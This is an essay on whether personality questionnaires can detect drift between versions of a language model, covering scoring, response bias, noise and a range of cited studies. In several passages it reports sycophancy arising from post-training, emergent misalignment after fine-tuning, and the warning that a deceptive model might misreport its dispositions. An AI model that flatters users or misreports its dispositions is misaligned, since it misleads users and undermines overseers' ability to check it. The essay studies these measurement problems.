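# Trait questionnaires as tests for change between versions of a language model

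## Trait questionnaires, model checkpoints and the vocabulary of measurement

A trait questionnaire is a fixed list of statements about oneself. A person rates each statement on a scale, and a scorer combines the ratings into a score for each trait, such as agreeableness or anxiety. Psychologists developed these questionnaires for people, but since the early 2020s researchers have also given them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models write text by predicting one word or word fragment after another.

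There is good reason to doubt that the scores describe what a model is like, though some researchers took them that way. A more modest argument for the questionnaires is that they may still detect change, since even a badly calibrated gauge can register movement. A developer could give a model the same questionnaire before and after each round of training and treat a jump in the scores as a warning that takes little effort to get. Software engineers call a fixed test that they rerun after every change a regression test, and the question is whether a trait questionnaire can serve as one.

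### From answers to a score

The International Personality Item Pool, or IPIP, is a public-domain collection of statements that researchers use to build questionnaires. Its 50-statement sample form includes "Am the life of the party", "Get stressed out easily" and "Insult people". Respondents rate how accurately each statement describes them, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate).

A statement is forward-keyed if agreeing with it counts towards a trait and reverse-keyed if agreeing counts against it. For agreeableness, "Have a soft heart" is forward-keyed and "Insult people" is reverse-keyed. Under the IPIP scoring rule, the scorer keeps the raw answer for a forward-keyed statement and subtracts the answer from 6 for a reverse-keyed one, so that 5 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 2. The scorer then sums the values, and can divide by the number of statements to put the result back on the 1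 to 5 scale.

The Mini-IPIP6, a short form that IPIP hosts, measures agreeableness with four statements. Suppose a respondent answers 4, 3, 2 and 1:

| Statement | Keying | Answer | Scored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathize with others' feelings | forward | 4 | 4 |
| Feel others' emotions | forward | 3 | 3 |
| Am not really interested in others | reverse | 2 | 4 |
| Am not interested in other people's problems | reverse | 1 | 5 |

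The values sum to 16, and the trait score is 4.0.

Reverse-keyed statements guard against response style, a habit of answering that has nothing to do with content. A respondent who marks 4 for everything gets the values 4, 4, 2 and 2, and lands on 3.0, the middle of the scale. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use the same logic to split any set of answers into a trait part and a bias part. Let F be the average raw answer to the forward-keyed statements and R the average raw answer to the reverse-keyed ones. On a 1 to 5 scale:

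- trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2
- bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

In the worked example F is 3.5 and R is 1.5, which gives a trait score of 4.0 and a bias of −0.5, a slight lean towards the low end of the scale. The respondent who marks 4 for every item gets a trait score of 3.0 and a bias of +1.0.

Most studies that give trait questionnaires to language models measure the Big Five traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They usually use the 44-statement Big Five Inventory (BFI) or the 300-statement IPIP-NEO. Shorter questionnaires include the 20-statement Mini-IPIP. *The mini-IPIP scales* (2006) reported acceptable consistency in people with only four statements per trait.

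Researchers often use the Short Dark Triad to measure ruthlessness. It has 27 statements, such as "Most people can be manipulated," with nine each for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Only five are reverse-keyed, and none of those is on the Machiavellianism scale, so a respondent who marks 4 for everything scores 4.0 on that scale. A model that had merely become more likely to agree with any statement would therefore appear more Machiavellian.

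### Giving the questionnaire to a model

The researcher writes a prompt that contains an instruction, one statement and the answer scale, and asks for a number. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the answer depends on how the researcher chooses among these words. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the researcher can always take the most probable word, which yields the same text every time, or draw at random from the distribution, using a setting called temperature to control how varied the draws are.

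Suppose a model gives "4" a probability of 60%, "5" a probability of 30% and "3" a probability of 10%. Taking the most probable answer returns 4 on every run. Random draws return a mixture that averages 4.2, so the researcher has to repeat the question many times and take the mean. If the probabilities are visible, the researcher can compute the 4.2 directly. Taking the most probable answer can miss a change between versions. If training moves ten percentage points from "4" to "5", the average rises to 4.3 while the most probable answer stays at 4.

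The researcher must also decide whether to present the statements together or one at a time, what order to put them in, and whether to assign the model a character to play. Meyer and colleagues put each statement in a fresh conversation, kept the wording of the human version and set the temperature to zero. IPIP advises its users that the order of the statements and the number of answer options generally make little difference for people. Researchers can't assume the same for language models, because small changes to the prompt can change their scores.

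### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, distinguishes internal consistency (answers to statements about the same trait correlate), test–retest reliability (the same questionnaire gives the same score on another occasion) and parallel-forms reliability (rewordings with the same meaning give the same score).

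A score is valid as a measure of agreeableness to the extent that evidence supports reading it that way. Lin stresses that evidence from one kind of respondent does not carry over to another, because changing the respondent changes what the score could mean. He also draws on a stricter, causal definition, under which a measure is valid only if the respondent really has the attribute and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. A regression test depends heavily on the second condition.

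The usual statistic for internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. Its standardised form is alpha = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r), where k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between pairs of statements. Nine statements with an average correlation of 0.61 give an alpha of 0.93. Psychologists commonly accept an alpha above about 0.7.

A test can have a high alpha and still measure the wrong thing entirely. Meyer and colleagues gave 29 scales and tasks to 56 models. Where all or nearly all the items were forward-keyed, the average correlation was 0.61 and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. Where forward and reverse keying were balanced, the average correlation fell to about zero. In people, consistency fell much less. Consistency produced by a real trait would have survived the balancing, because a trait pushes answers to forward and reverse items in opposite directions. The consistency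 of the unbalanced scales came mostly from each model's tendency to answer towards one end of the response range. Five of the 56 models gave the same number for every statement in the IPIP-NEO, which is perfectly consistent but carries no information about personality.

### What an absolute score can and cannot tell

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) makes the best case for absolute scores, which describe a model without reference to an earlier version. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version of this preprint in 2025. The researchers tested 18 models by the standards that psychologists apply to a new questionnaire for people.

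Those standards need many respondents, and a model is only one. Serapio-García and colleagues created a sample by varying the prompt. They combined 50 short biographies (one includes the line "I like to remodel homes") with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the answer scale, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each respondent rated 419 statements from the IPIP-NEO, the BFI and 11 tests of related subjects such as mood and aggression. This produced 523,750 answers per model, and each answer was the option to which the model gave the highest probability.

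The researchers then checked reliability with alpha and two similar statistics, and validity by comparing scores across tests. For example, agreeableness on the IPIP-NEO should correlate with agreeableness on the BFI and much less with the other four BFI traits. They required an average gap of at least 0.40 between the two kinds of correlation. Agreeableness should also relate to the 11 other tests as it does in people, for instance by correlating negatively with aggression. The numbers below are averages over the five traits.

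| Model | Correlation between the two inventories | Gap over non-matching traits |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.23 |
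| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Six base models | −0.01 to 0.05 | −0.24 to 0.01 |

Five models reached the 0.40 mark, and the same five did acceptably or better on reliability and on the comparison with other tests. Base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, failed throughout. Scores also generally rose with the trait level requested in the prompt. Across nine levels, the rank correlation between the requested level and the score averaged 0.80 or more in 11 of the 12 models tested.

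This is a serious result, but the sample limits what it can prove. The 1,250 respondents varied because of the biographies and wordings that the researchers supplied. The correlations therefore show that a capable model plays an assigned role consistently across two questionnaires, but provide little evidence of how the same model would score without a role. The 11 outside tests were also questionnaires, although in a further experiment with four models the requested personality also appeared in social media posts. In St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, Serapio-García also cautions that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable on a questionnaire and still behave aggressively in real tasks.

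A person's score gets its meaning from other people's scores, and the objections to absolute scores start there. IPIP suggests taking the mean and standard deviation of a comparable sample and calling anyone within half a standard deviation of the mean "average". It is unclear what a comparable sample of models would be, since one developer can publish many variants of one system. Even a suitable sample might not help. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models and found that differences between models made up only 3% of the variance in scores.

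Scores also depend on wording and format. Lin cites models that agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared direct statements with short scenarios aimed at the same traits, and the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (the average correlation was −0.07). Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the differences between models on the Big Five to bias towards one end of the scale, compared with 9–16% of the differences between people.

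Questionnaire scores are also weakly linked to behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), models' Big Five answers were as internally consistent as people's but correlated with behaviour at only about 0.06 to 0.07. However, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that profiles from repeated runs contain stable information about which model produced them. It is still unclear what that information reflects.

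### How a model changes

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pre-training adjusts them on a very large body of text until the model predicts the next word well. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into an assistant. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Neighbouring checkpoints give the cleanest comparison, because the developer knows exactly what training separates them.

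One form of post-training is fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as well-written answers to users' questions. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts, a person or program grades them, and the algorithm makes the better-graded attempts more likely. The grader can reward behavior the developer did not intend. Meyer and colleagues mention sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, as a side effect of post-training. An unintended change like this in a model's dispositions from one version to the next is called drift.

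A release is a version that a developer offers to users. It may differ from the previous release by a little fine-tuning or by new pre-training. After new pre-training, comparing the releases is more like comparing two people than testing one person twice. Lin points out that Big Five statements can appear word for word in text collected from the web, so the new training text may include the questionnaire.

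Users and outside researchers also cannot tell from a product's name which weights it uses, because a company can replace them without announcing it or changing the name. A company can also keep the weights and rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. Some companies offer dated versions that are meant to stay fixed, but they can withdraw these. Meyer and colleagues used the companies' own interfaces to give their ten proprietary models the personality questionnaire on April 15, 2026 and the risk tasks on May 27. An outside researcher has no direct way to check that the weights behind each name stayed the same over those six weeks.

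## The argument that a change can be read when the level cannot

An outsider who cannot tell whether a company has replaced a chatbot's weights can still give it the same fifty statements every month and compare the answers, and a developer can do the same with two checkpoints. This kind of comparison works well enough with a bathroom scale. If the scale always reads two kilograms too high, every reading is wrong, but someone whose reading falls from 82 to 79 kilograms has still lost three kilograms.

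Defenders of using questionnaires to detect change can accept most of the objections to absolute scores. Nobody knows what a comparable sample of models would be, but the test doesn't need one because it compares a model with an earlier version of itself. Scores depend on wording, but the researcher can keep the wording fixed. Subtracting one score from the other removes the response bias that Meyer and colleagues found, provided that the bias is the same in both checkpoints.

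Some researchers already use questionnaires this way. *coTherapist* (2026) gave several variants of a small language model for mental health professionals a 50-statement Big Five questionnaire and two other personality tests. The paper grants that an AI "cannot truly have a personality", but takes the profiles as a clue to the tendencies that different training strategies produce. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, gave a questionnaire on moral values to versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 before and after fine-tuning. They say they wanted it to show divergence from the original model, not to identify misalignment.

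### The premises

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. A researcher can estimate the random error in a score, and that error is smaller than the changes that matter.
2. Whatever distorts the answers distorts them in the same way at both checkpoints.
3. When the scores change, behaviour that the developer cares about changes too.
4. The questionnaire costs less than other tests, or finds things that they miss.

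So a developer should run it at every checkpoint.

A developer can do a lot to make the premise about random error true by asking each statement many times and averaging the answers. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2025) casts doubt on this, because models in that study did not answer consistently across minor variations of the prompt. Keeping the prompt fixed avoids that source of random error, but a change that appears under one wording may not appear under another, and users do not talk to a chatbot in the wording of a questionnaire.

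Repeating the questionnaire does not support the premise that the distortion is constant between versions. If a model has learned to give flattering answers, a thousand repetitions will measure those answers very precisely, with the flattery included.

### What a change in score is made of

Suppose that a trait has some true level θ (theta), and that the questionnaire turns it into a score S according to

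S = a + bθ + e

Here a is the offset, the amount that the model's way of answering adds to the score whatever the trait level is. The slope b is the number of points the score moves when the trait moves by one point, and e is random error. For a language model, θ can stand for how agreeably the model behaves, on average, in the conversations the developer cares about, and need not be an inner quality.

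With subscripts 1 and 2 for the earlier and later checkpoints, and Δ for the later value minus the earlier one, subtracting the two scores gives

ΔS = (a₂ − a₁) + (b₂θ₂ − b₁θ₁) + (e₂ − e₁)

Adding and subtracting b₁θ₂ in the middle bracket splits it into a part due to the trait and a part due to the slope:

ΔS = Δa + b₁Δθ + θ₂Δb + Δe

The developer is interested only in b₁Δθ. If the offset and slope stay constant, Δa and Δb are zero and the score change is bΔθ plus random error. The table below shows what happens when either or both change, leaving out random error.

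| Checkpoint | Offset | Slope | Trait | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Later, nothing else changed | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Later, larger offset | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Later, smaller slope, same trait | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 3.48 |

With a constant flattering offset of 0.6, the score falls by 0.2, the same as the trait. If the same training also makes the model a little more flattering about itself, the score rises by 0.1 while the trait falls. In the last row, the trait does not change, but the slope shrinks by a tenth, which lowers the score by 0.32 because the change in slope multiplies the whole trait level.

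A constant offset and slope are not enough either, because the slope could be zero, as it is for a fuel gauge with a stuck needle. When θ is defined by behaviour, the premise that scores and behaviour change together means that the slope b is clearly above zero.

If the slope is constant but not 1, the measured change has the right direction but the wrong size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used a separate language model to label medical answers as harmful or safe. On known answers, it labelled every correct answer safe but caught only 77% of the harmful ones, which makes the offset 0 and the slope 0.77. If the true share of harmful answers rose from 10% to 50%, the labelled share would rise from 7.7% to 38.5%, or about 31 points instead of 40. Dividing the measured change by the slope corrects its size, but for agreeableness it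 is hard to think what could serve as the known answers needed to estimate the slope.

### A fixed judge and a changing respondent

Kaplan also gives the most careful version of the argument that constant errors cancel, though it concerns an AI judge rather than a questionnaire. Kaplan asks a model questions before and after fine-tuning and has another AI model judge the replies. The judge may well be less capable than the model it judges, but Kaplan argues that this matters little because the judge's blind spots and biases "cancel in the comparison" as long as they are the same before and after.

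In that design, a and b belong to the judge, which stays fixed between the two measurements. In a questionnaire, the model under test picks the number itself, so the training that moves the trait can also change the offset a and the slope b, because the same weights set all three. The bathroom scale analogy depends on the scale being separate from the person who stands on it. Kaplan's answer to how drift can be detected is "Not by asking the model", because the parameters whose change is in question also produce the model's description of itself.

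Kaplan argues that the judge's errors cancel, citing a null test in which two samples of replies from the same model showed no difference beyond chance. But that test used an unchanged model, so it cannot show that the judge errs equally often once training has changed the replies. For instance, Kaplan's judge did poorly on replies that misunderstood the question, so a fine-tune that made such replies more common would have shifted the judge's errors even though the judge itself stayed the same. Still, a fixed judge removes one source of change that a questionnaire leaves in.

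There are signs that the offset and slope change. Meyer and colleagues found that the bias towards one end of the scale declines as models become more capable, so a developer who compares a release with a more capable successor should expect a change in offset. If every statement is forward-keyed, a bias that shrinks from +0.5 to +0.2 lowers the score by 0.3 even if the trait is unchanged. Balanced keying corrects for this bias but not for flattery, because a model that picks the flattering answer agrees with "Have a soft heart" and disagrees with "Insult people", as an agreeable model would.

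Fine-tuning can also change how a model uses the scale. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers gave the BFI to three versions of GPT-4o while it played 100 assigned characters. The original version chose 1 or 5 for 29.8% of its answers. The version fine-tuned on insecure code did so for 60.4%, and the version fine-tuned on secure code for 27.1%.

A larger training step produced a result close to the table's row with the growing offset. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared four base models with their assistant versions, using identical prompts. Questionnaire scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.88 points on average. A measure of the same qualities in generated text rose in seven comparisons and fell in five, with an average change of zero. The two measures use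 different scales, so the gap between them can't be measured exactly, but a developer who watched only the questionnaire would have reported a marked improvement in character. Turning a base model into an assistant is a far bigger change than the one between neighbouring checkpoints, where the offset has less opportunity to move.

### Something changed, this much changed, nothing changed

"Detecting change" covers at least three claims that rest on different premises, though defenders tend to treat them as one.

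The most modest claim is that something in the model changed. It requires only a score difference larger than random error and an identical procedure on both occasions. The claim holds however much the offset and slope changed, since a change in either is also a change in the model. Kaplan's objection to self-report does not count against this claim.

The claim that something has changed is also the least informative one for a developer, who has just trained the model and knows that the weights are different. An outsider learns more from it, but only that some part of the system has changed. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) varied only the interviewer's manner across 100 sessions with commercial chatbots. On a seven-question anxiety scale that runs from 0 to 21, the average was 0.04 after a neutral interview and 14.0 after one in the style of cognitive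 therapy. A company might produce a similar jump by rewriting its system prompt, without any training.

A trait score is not even the best statistic for this claim. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, proposes a simpler one for successive versions of a system:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here x is a request from a fixed set, and g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t gives it, such as answering or declining to answer. D is the share of requests on which the two versions' outcomes differ. On a questionnaire, where the outcome is the chosen number, D can detect changes that cancel out in the trait score. For example, if ten statements measure agreeableness, and three of the scored values rise by a point between versions while three fall by a point, the trait score stays the same but D is 0.6.

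The noise in D can be large, however. The earlier example model splits its answers 60%, 30% and 10% between three numbers, so two random draws from it disagree 54% of the time. D for such a statement would therefore average 0.54 when the model is compared with itself. A researcher has to know that figure before interpreting D, or else take the most probable answer every time.

People usually want to claim that a trait changed by a specific amount. This again requires a small random error, along with a constant offset and a constant slope whose value is known. If the developer wants only the direction of the change, a positive slope is enough, even if its value is unknown. Everything in the previous subsection is relevant to claims about the amount of change.

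A developer who releases a model because its scores held steady is claiming, at least implicitly, that nothing changed. That claim requires much more than the claim that something changed. The random error has to be small enough for a change that matters to be detectable. The slope has to be well above zero. And no two changes may cancel each other. For example, if the trait falls from 3.2 to 2.9 while the flattering offset grows from 0.6 to 0.9, the score is 3.8 both times. For every null result, Kaplan reports how large a change could have gone undetected. This is good practice, but for a questionnaire the bound applies to the score, and it carries over to the trait only if the distortion stayed constant.

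### What a passing regression test covers

Software engineers have long experience with this last claim. Suppose a program calculates delivery charges, and its engineers keep a list of ten orders with the correct charge for each. Whenever someone edits the program, they run all ten again. If a charge comes out differently, the edit has broken something that used to work, which engineers call a regression. If all ten match, the program still handles those ten orders correctly. But if none of the ten goes abroad, the test will pass even if the edit broke the charges for deliveries abroad.

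Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, applies regression testing to products that include a language model. The behaviour of these products can change without any edit to the program, for instance when someone adds documents to the collection the model searches. Zhou notes that traditional testing relies on getting the same output from the same input and on having an oracle, which is a way of knowing the correct output, and that both are lost with machine learning.

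A trait questionnaire has no oracle, since "Get stressed out easily" has no correct answer for a language model. The earlier checkpoint's score has to serve as one. The test therefore cannot detect problems that were already present at the earlier checkpoint. For example, a model that is equally ruthless at the first and tenth checkpoints passes every time. A model may also fail because it has improved. *RADE* makes the same point about D, where a nonzero value only identifies requests that someone should inspect.

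Whether a change is detected also depends on the baseline. If a developer compares each checkpoint only with the one before it and ignores differences under 0.1, a score that drops by 0.05 each time will fall a full point over twenty checkpoints without being flagged. Comparing every checkpoint with a fixed early one avoids this.

A Big Five questionnaire also has no items on whether a model writes insecure code or gives dangerous medical advice. Adding traits helps only if the developer looks at each one separately. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, an average over seven dimensions barely moved while one of them fell by about 18 points.

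Unlike the delivery-charge program, which cannot learn its ten test orders, a language model can learn a questionnaire. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) strongly defends regular re-testing, and wants developers to give the same set of probes, "or a calibrated rotating variant", repeatedly over a model's life. Rotation protects against memorised answers but reopens the problem of constancy, because new statements have their own offset and slope. This is presumably why the paper asks for calibration. However, it argues that the test must measure behaviour under pressure, such as whether a model gives way to a user who insists on a falsehood, and that giving models human personality inventories does not do this.

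### Behaviour and cost

Vaugrante and colleagues make the clearest case for using self-report as a check on training. They propose asking models about their own safety-relevant dispositions during and after fine-tuning, and treating the answers as "a complementary diagnostic alongside behavioral evaluations". Their evidence comes from models in which they had induced emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow flawed data. These models rated themselves as more harmful when they had become so, and as less harmful after corrective training. Most of the questions, such as whether the model was good or evil, were blunter than those in a trait questionnaire.

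They also warn that a model capable of strategic deception might misreport, and that self-reports are not sufficient for oversight. On the opposing side, *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that self-report can fail to match behaviour, depending on the subject of the fine-tuning data, and also cautions against relying on it alone. The two sides still disagree about how often self-report and behaviour change together, and whether a developer can tell in advance when they will.

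Vaugrante and colleagues raise another possibility, that a model trained on harmful examples learns to describe itself as harmful without examining itself. This objection to a regression test is weaker than it sounds, because the test doesn't require the model to have insight into itself. It only requires that training which makes the model's behaviour worse also changes how it describes itself. The test can fail when training affects only one of the two, as when a developer teaches a model how to talk about itself.

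*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* found near-zero correlations between Big Five scores and behaviour, but these are also less damaging to the argument than they seem. The paper calculated them within each model, over 54 combinations of settings such as temperature and system prompt, with the weights unchanged. A large shift from training may move both scores and behaviour even if these small variations produce no correlation. But the result doesn't support the premise that scores and behaviour change together, either.

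In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) hope that a model's report on itself could be "a cheap first-pass diagnostic before full benchmark evaluation". They note that safety benchmarks are costly and tedious to repeat for every fine-tuned variant. They ran 1,523 benchmark prompts on each of 213 fine-tuned models, which gave an AI judge some 324,000 replies to grade. A 50-statement questionnaire would need only 10,650 single-digit answers and no judge. Repeating it twenty times to reduce noise would bring that to 213,000 answers, though a digit still takes much less computation than a paragraph. Yoshida and colleagues, however, train a small add-on that makes a model describe how its behaviour has shifted, rather than using a questionnaire. Models questioned without the add-on did worse on average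 than random guessing.

"Complementary" and "first-pass" also describe different uses. If the developer runs the full benchmarks at every checkpoint anyway, the questionnaire saves nothing and is useful only if it finds something they miss. If the developer uses it to choose which checkpoints get the full benchmarks, it can save a lot, but the bad checkpoints it misses are never fully evaluated. Suppose that ten of 100 checkpoints have harmful drift and that a full evaluation costs 100 times as much as the questionnaire. A questionnaire that flags six of the ten, along with nine of the 90 sound ones, sends 15 checkpoints to full evaluation. The total cost is 1,600 units instead of 10,000, and a developer might accept missing four bad checkpoints in return. But if the flags are unrelated to behaviour, the 15 checkpoints will include one or two bad ones on average, and the developer could do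 as well by picking 15 at random without the questionnaire.

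## How much scores move when the model has not changed

A developer who sees agreeableness fall by 0.2 points after training needs to know how far the score would have moved without it. A null test measures this by comparing a model with itself, so any difference is noise. The typical size of those differences is the noise floor. It depends on what the researcher allows to vary between the two measurements, and the table lists these kinds of variation from narrowest to widest.

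| What varies | Null test | What averages it out |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of answer | Same prompt, same checkpoint, asked twice | More repeats |
| Question order | Same statements in two shuffled orders | More orders |
| Wording and answer format | Two prompts with the same meaning | More prompts |
| Conversation history, reasoning | Same statements with the setting changed | Nothing; keep the setting fixed |
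| Server and software | Same prompts on two machines | More machines |
| Training run | Same data, trained again with another random seed | More training runs |

### Asking the same question again

The earlier example model answers "4" to a statement 60% of the time, "5" 30% and "3" 10%, so its answers have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.6 points. If a trait score is the average of ten such statements, each asked once, its standard deviation is 0.6/√10, or 0.19. The difference between two runs is typically larger, about 0.27, because both runs contain noise. Asking every statement twenty times reduces the typical difference to 0.06.

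In the data behind *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), three statements happened to appear twice with identical prompts. Across 50 models, the two answers matched 70.5% of the time and correlated at only 0.55. For 35 other statements that recurred in different questionnaires, the models' averages correlated at 0.915. These correlations show whether models keep their ranking, but not how many points one model's score moves, which is what a developer needs to know.

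*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* gave seven questionnaires five times each to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A classifier trained on four of the runs identified the model from its answers in the fifth 81–83% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. So answers usually vary less between runs of one model than between different models, but two checkpoints of one model may differ far less than two different models do.

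Missing answers can also change a score. In the same study, 13% of the statements still had no usable answer after up to five attempts, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 the figure was 38%. The researchers computed each trait score from the remaining answers, so a model that declines different statements on two occasions can get two different scores even if every answer it does give stays the same.

### Question order

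The most detailed tests of how much trait questionnaire scores vary in an unchanged model are in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, AAAI 2026). Its methods section lists 29 models, from 1 billion to 671 billion parameters. The study used the Big Five Inventory (BFI) and the Short Dark Triad, and collected over two million answers.

In the test of order, each model answered the statements one at a time within a single conversation, in 250 random orders, always giving its most probable answer. The answer to a statement could therefore vary only because of the questions and answers before it. The variation shrank as models grew, but the standard deviation for a single statement stayed above 0.3 even in models with more than 400 billion parameters. Answering 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth gives a standard deviation of 0.3.

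The evidence on very large models is limited. Only four of the models in the order experiment had 50 billion parameters or more, and only one, Llama 3.1 405B, had more than 400 billion. The two DeepSeek models of 671 billion were used only in the reasoning experiments. Tosato and colleagues also suspect that some of the larger models' added steadiness is a ceiling effect, because these models gave more extreme answers, and an answer at the end of the scale can move in only one direction.

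If the standard deviation for one statement is 0.3, the standard deviation for the average of the nine statements on a Short Dark Triad scale is 0.1 when the statements move independently, and 0.3 when a given order pushes them all the same way. Averaging over 250 random orders reduces either figure to 0.02 or less. A researcher can also remove order noise by putting each statement in a fresh conversation, as Meyer and colleagues did.

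Not every model is sensitive to question order. In *CAPE* (2025), the Big Five profiles of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo stayed stable under three ways of ordering the questions, while those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted, especially when statements about the same trait were grouped together.

### Wording and answer format

Tosato and colleagues also had a language model write 100 paraphrases of every statement, and two of the researchers checked them. Paraphrasing significantly increased the variation in scores beyond what shuffling had produced in models with 50 billion parameters or more, but not in smaller models.

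The researchers rewrote both questionnaires for AI to test whether scores were unstable because the statements asked a chatbot about human moods. For example, "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects". Scores on the rewritten statements varied about as much as scores on the originals.

Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, compared the size of the prompt's effect with that of the thing a researcher wants to measure. They had 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters play five characters, each given in a short description. For each character and statement, they built 625 prompts with the same meaning by combining five wordings of the character, five of the instruction, five of the statement and five sets of answer symbols, such as 1–5, A–E and I–V.

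The study read the probabilities of the five answers directly, so random draws added no noise. It compared prompts using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far along the scale, to turn one set of answers into the other. Moving ten percentage points from "4" to "5" gives a distance of 0.1. Averaged over pairs of equivalent prompts, the distance on the BFI ranged from 0.50 to 1.05, or about half a step to a full step on the five-point scale. On the Short Dark Triad it ranged from 0.52 to 1.06. The two 14-billion-parameter models had distances of just under 0.6 on the BFI and just over 0.7 on the Short Dark Triad. In most models, changes to the instruction and the answer symbols moved the answers more than changes to the wording of the statement or the character.

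Schwager and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation each part of the prompt explained. Their artefact share is

artefact share = (P + I + W + O) / (P + I + W + O + C)

where P, I, W and O are the shares explained by the wording of the character, the instruction, the wording of the statement and the answer symbols, and C is the share explained by which character the model was playing. Above 50%, changes that should not matter explain more than the change that should. Some BFI statements exceeded 50% even in the 14-billion-parameter models. On the Short Dark Triad, the median statement reached 80–100% in most models.

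These percentages depend on the characters. A character who enjoys street photography and yoga and puts off reviewing her finances has no obvious level of psychopathy, and the researchers concede that such descriptions may be too weak to anchor the traits. Characters that differed more would have lowered the artefact share without making the models any steadier. The distances of half a step or more don't depend on how much the characters differ, so they matter more for a regression test. However, they apply to single statements in small models, and they partly cancel in a trait score if the prompts push different statements in different directions.

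Larger models may answer more consistently. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures*, GPT-5.4 changed its answers relatively little under a second, equivalent prompt, while several other models shifted more. But the researchers ran the second prompt two months after the first, so silent updates may have caused some of the shifts. Wording can also matter very little in tasks other than questionnaires. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributed less than 0.5% of the variance in one set of safety ratings to the wording of the prompt. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. Those tasks have answers that are right or clearly safe, whereas a model rating how quiet it is has little to keep its answer the same across prompts.

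### Conversation history and reasoning

In Tosato and colleagues' experiments, keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation made models with at least 50 billion parameters more consistent and smaller models much less consistent.

Variation was greater when models reasoned before answering than when they did not, and in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models it grew with the amount of reasoning. The researchers suggest that a model reasons differently on each run and so reaches different conclusions. In most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models, the final answer became more probable even as the variation increased. A researcher who looked only at the probability of the final digit would therefore think a reasoning model was steadier than it is. Finding the noise floor requires repeating the whole process, including the reasoning.

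These settings are best treated as part of the test, because averaging over them would mix two different measurements. Kaplan found that reasoning can hide a change that is clear in a model's answers when reasoning is off.

### The server and the software

On most servers, always taking the most probable answer doesn't remove all random variation. Computers round the result after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can change the order of the sums, so a user's answer can depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

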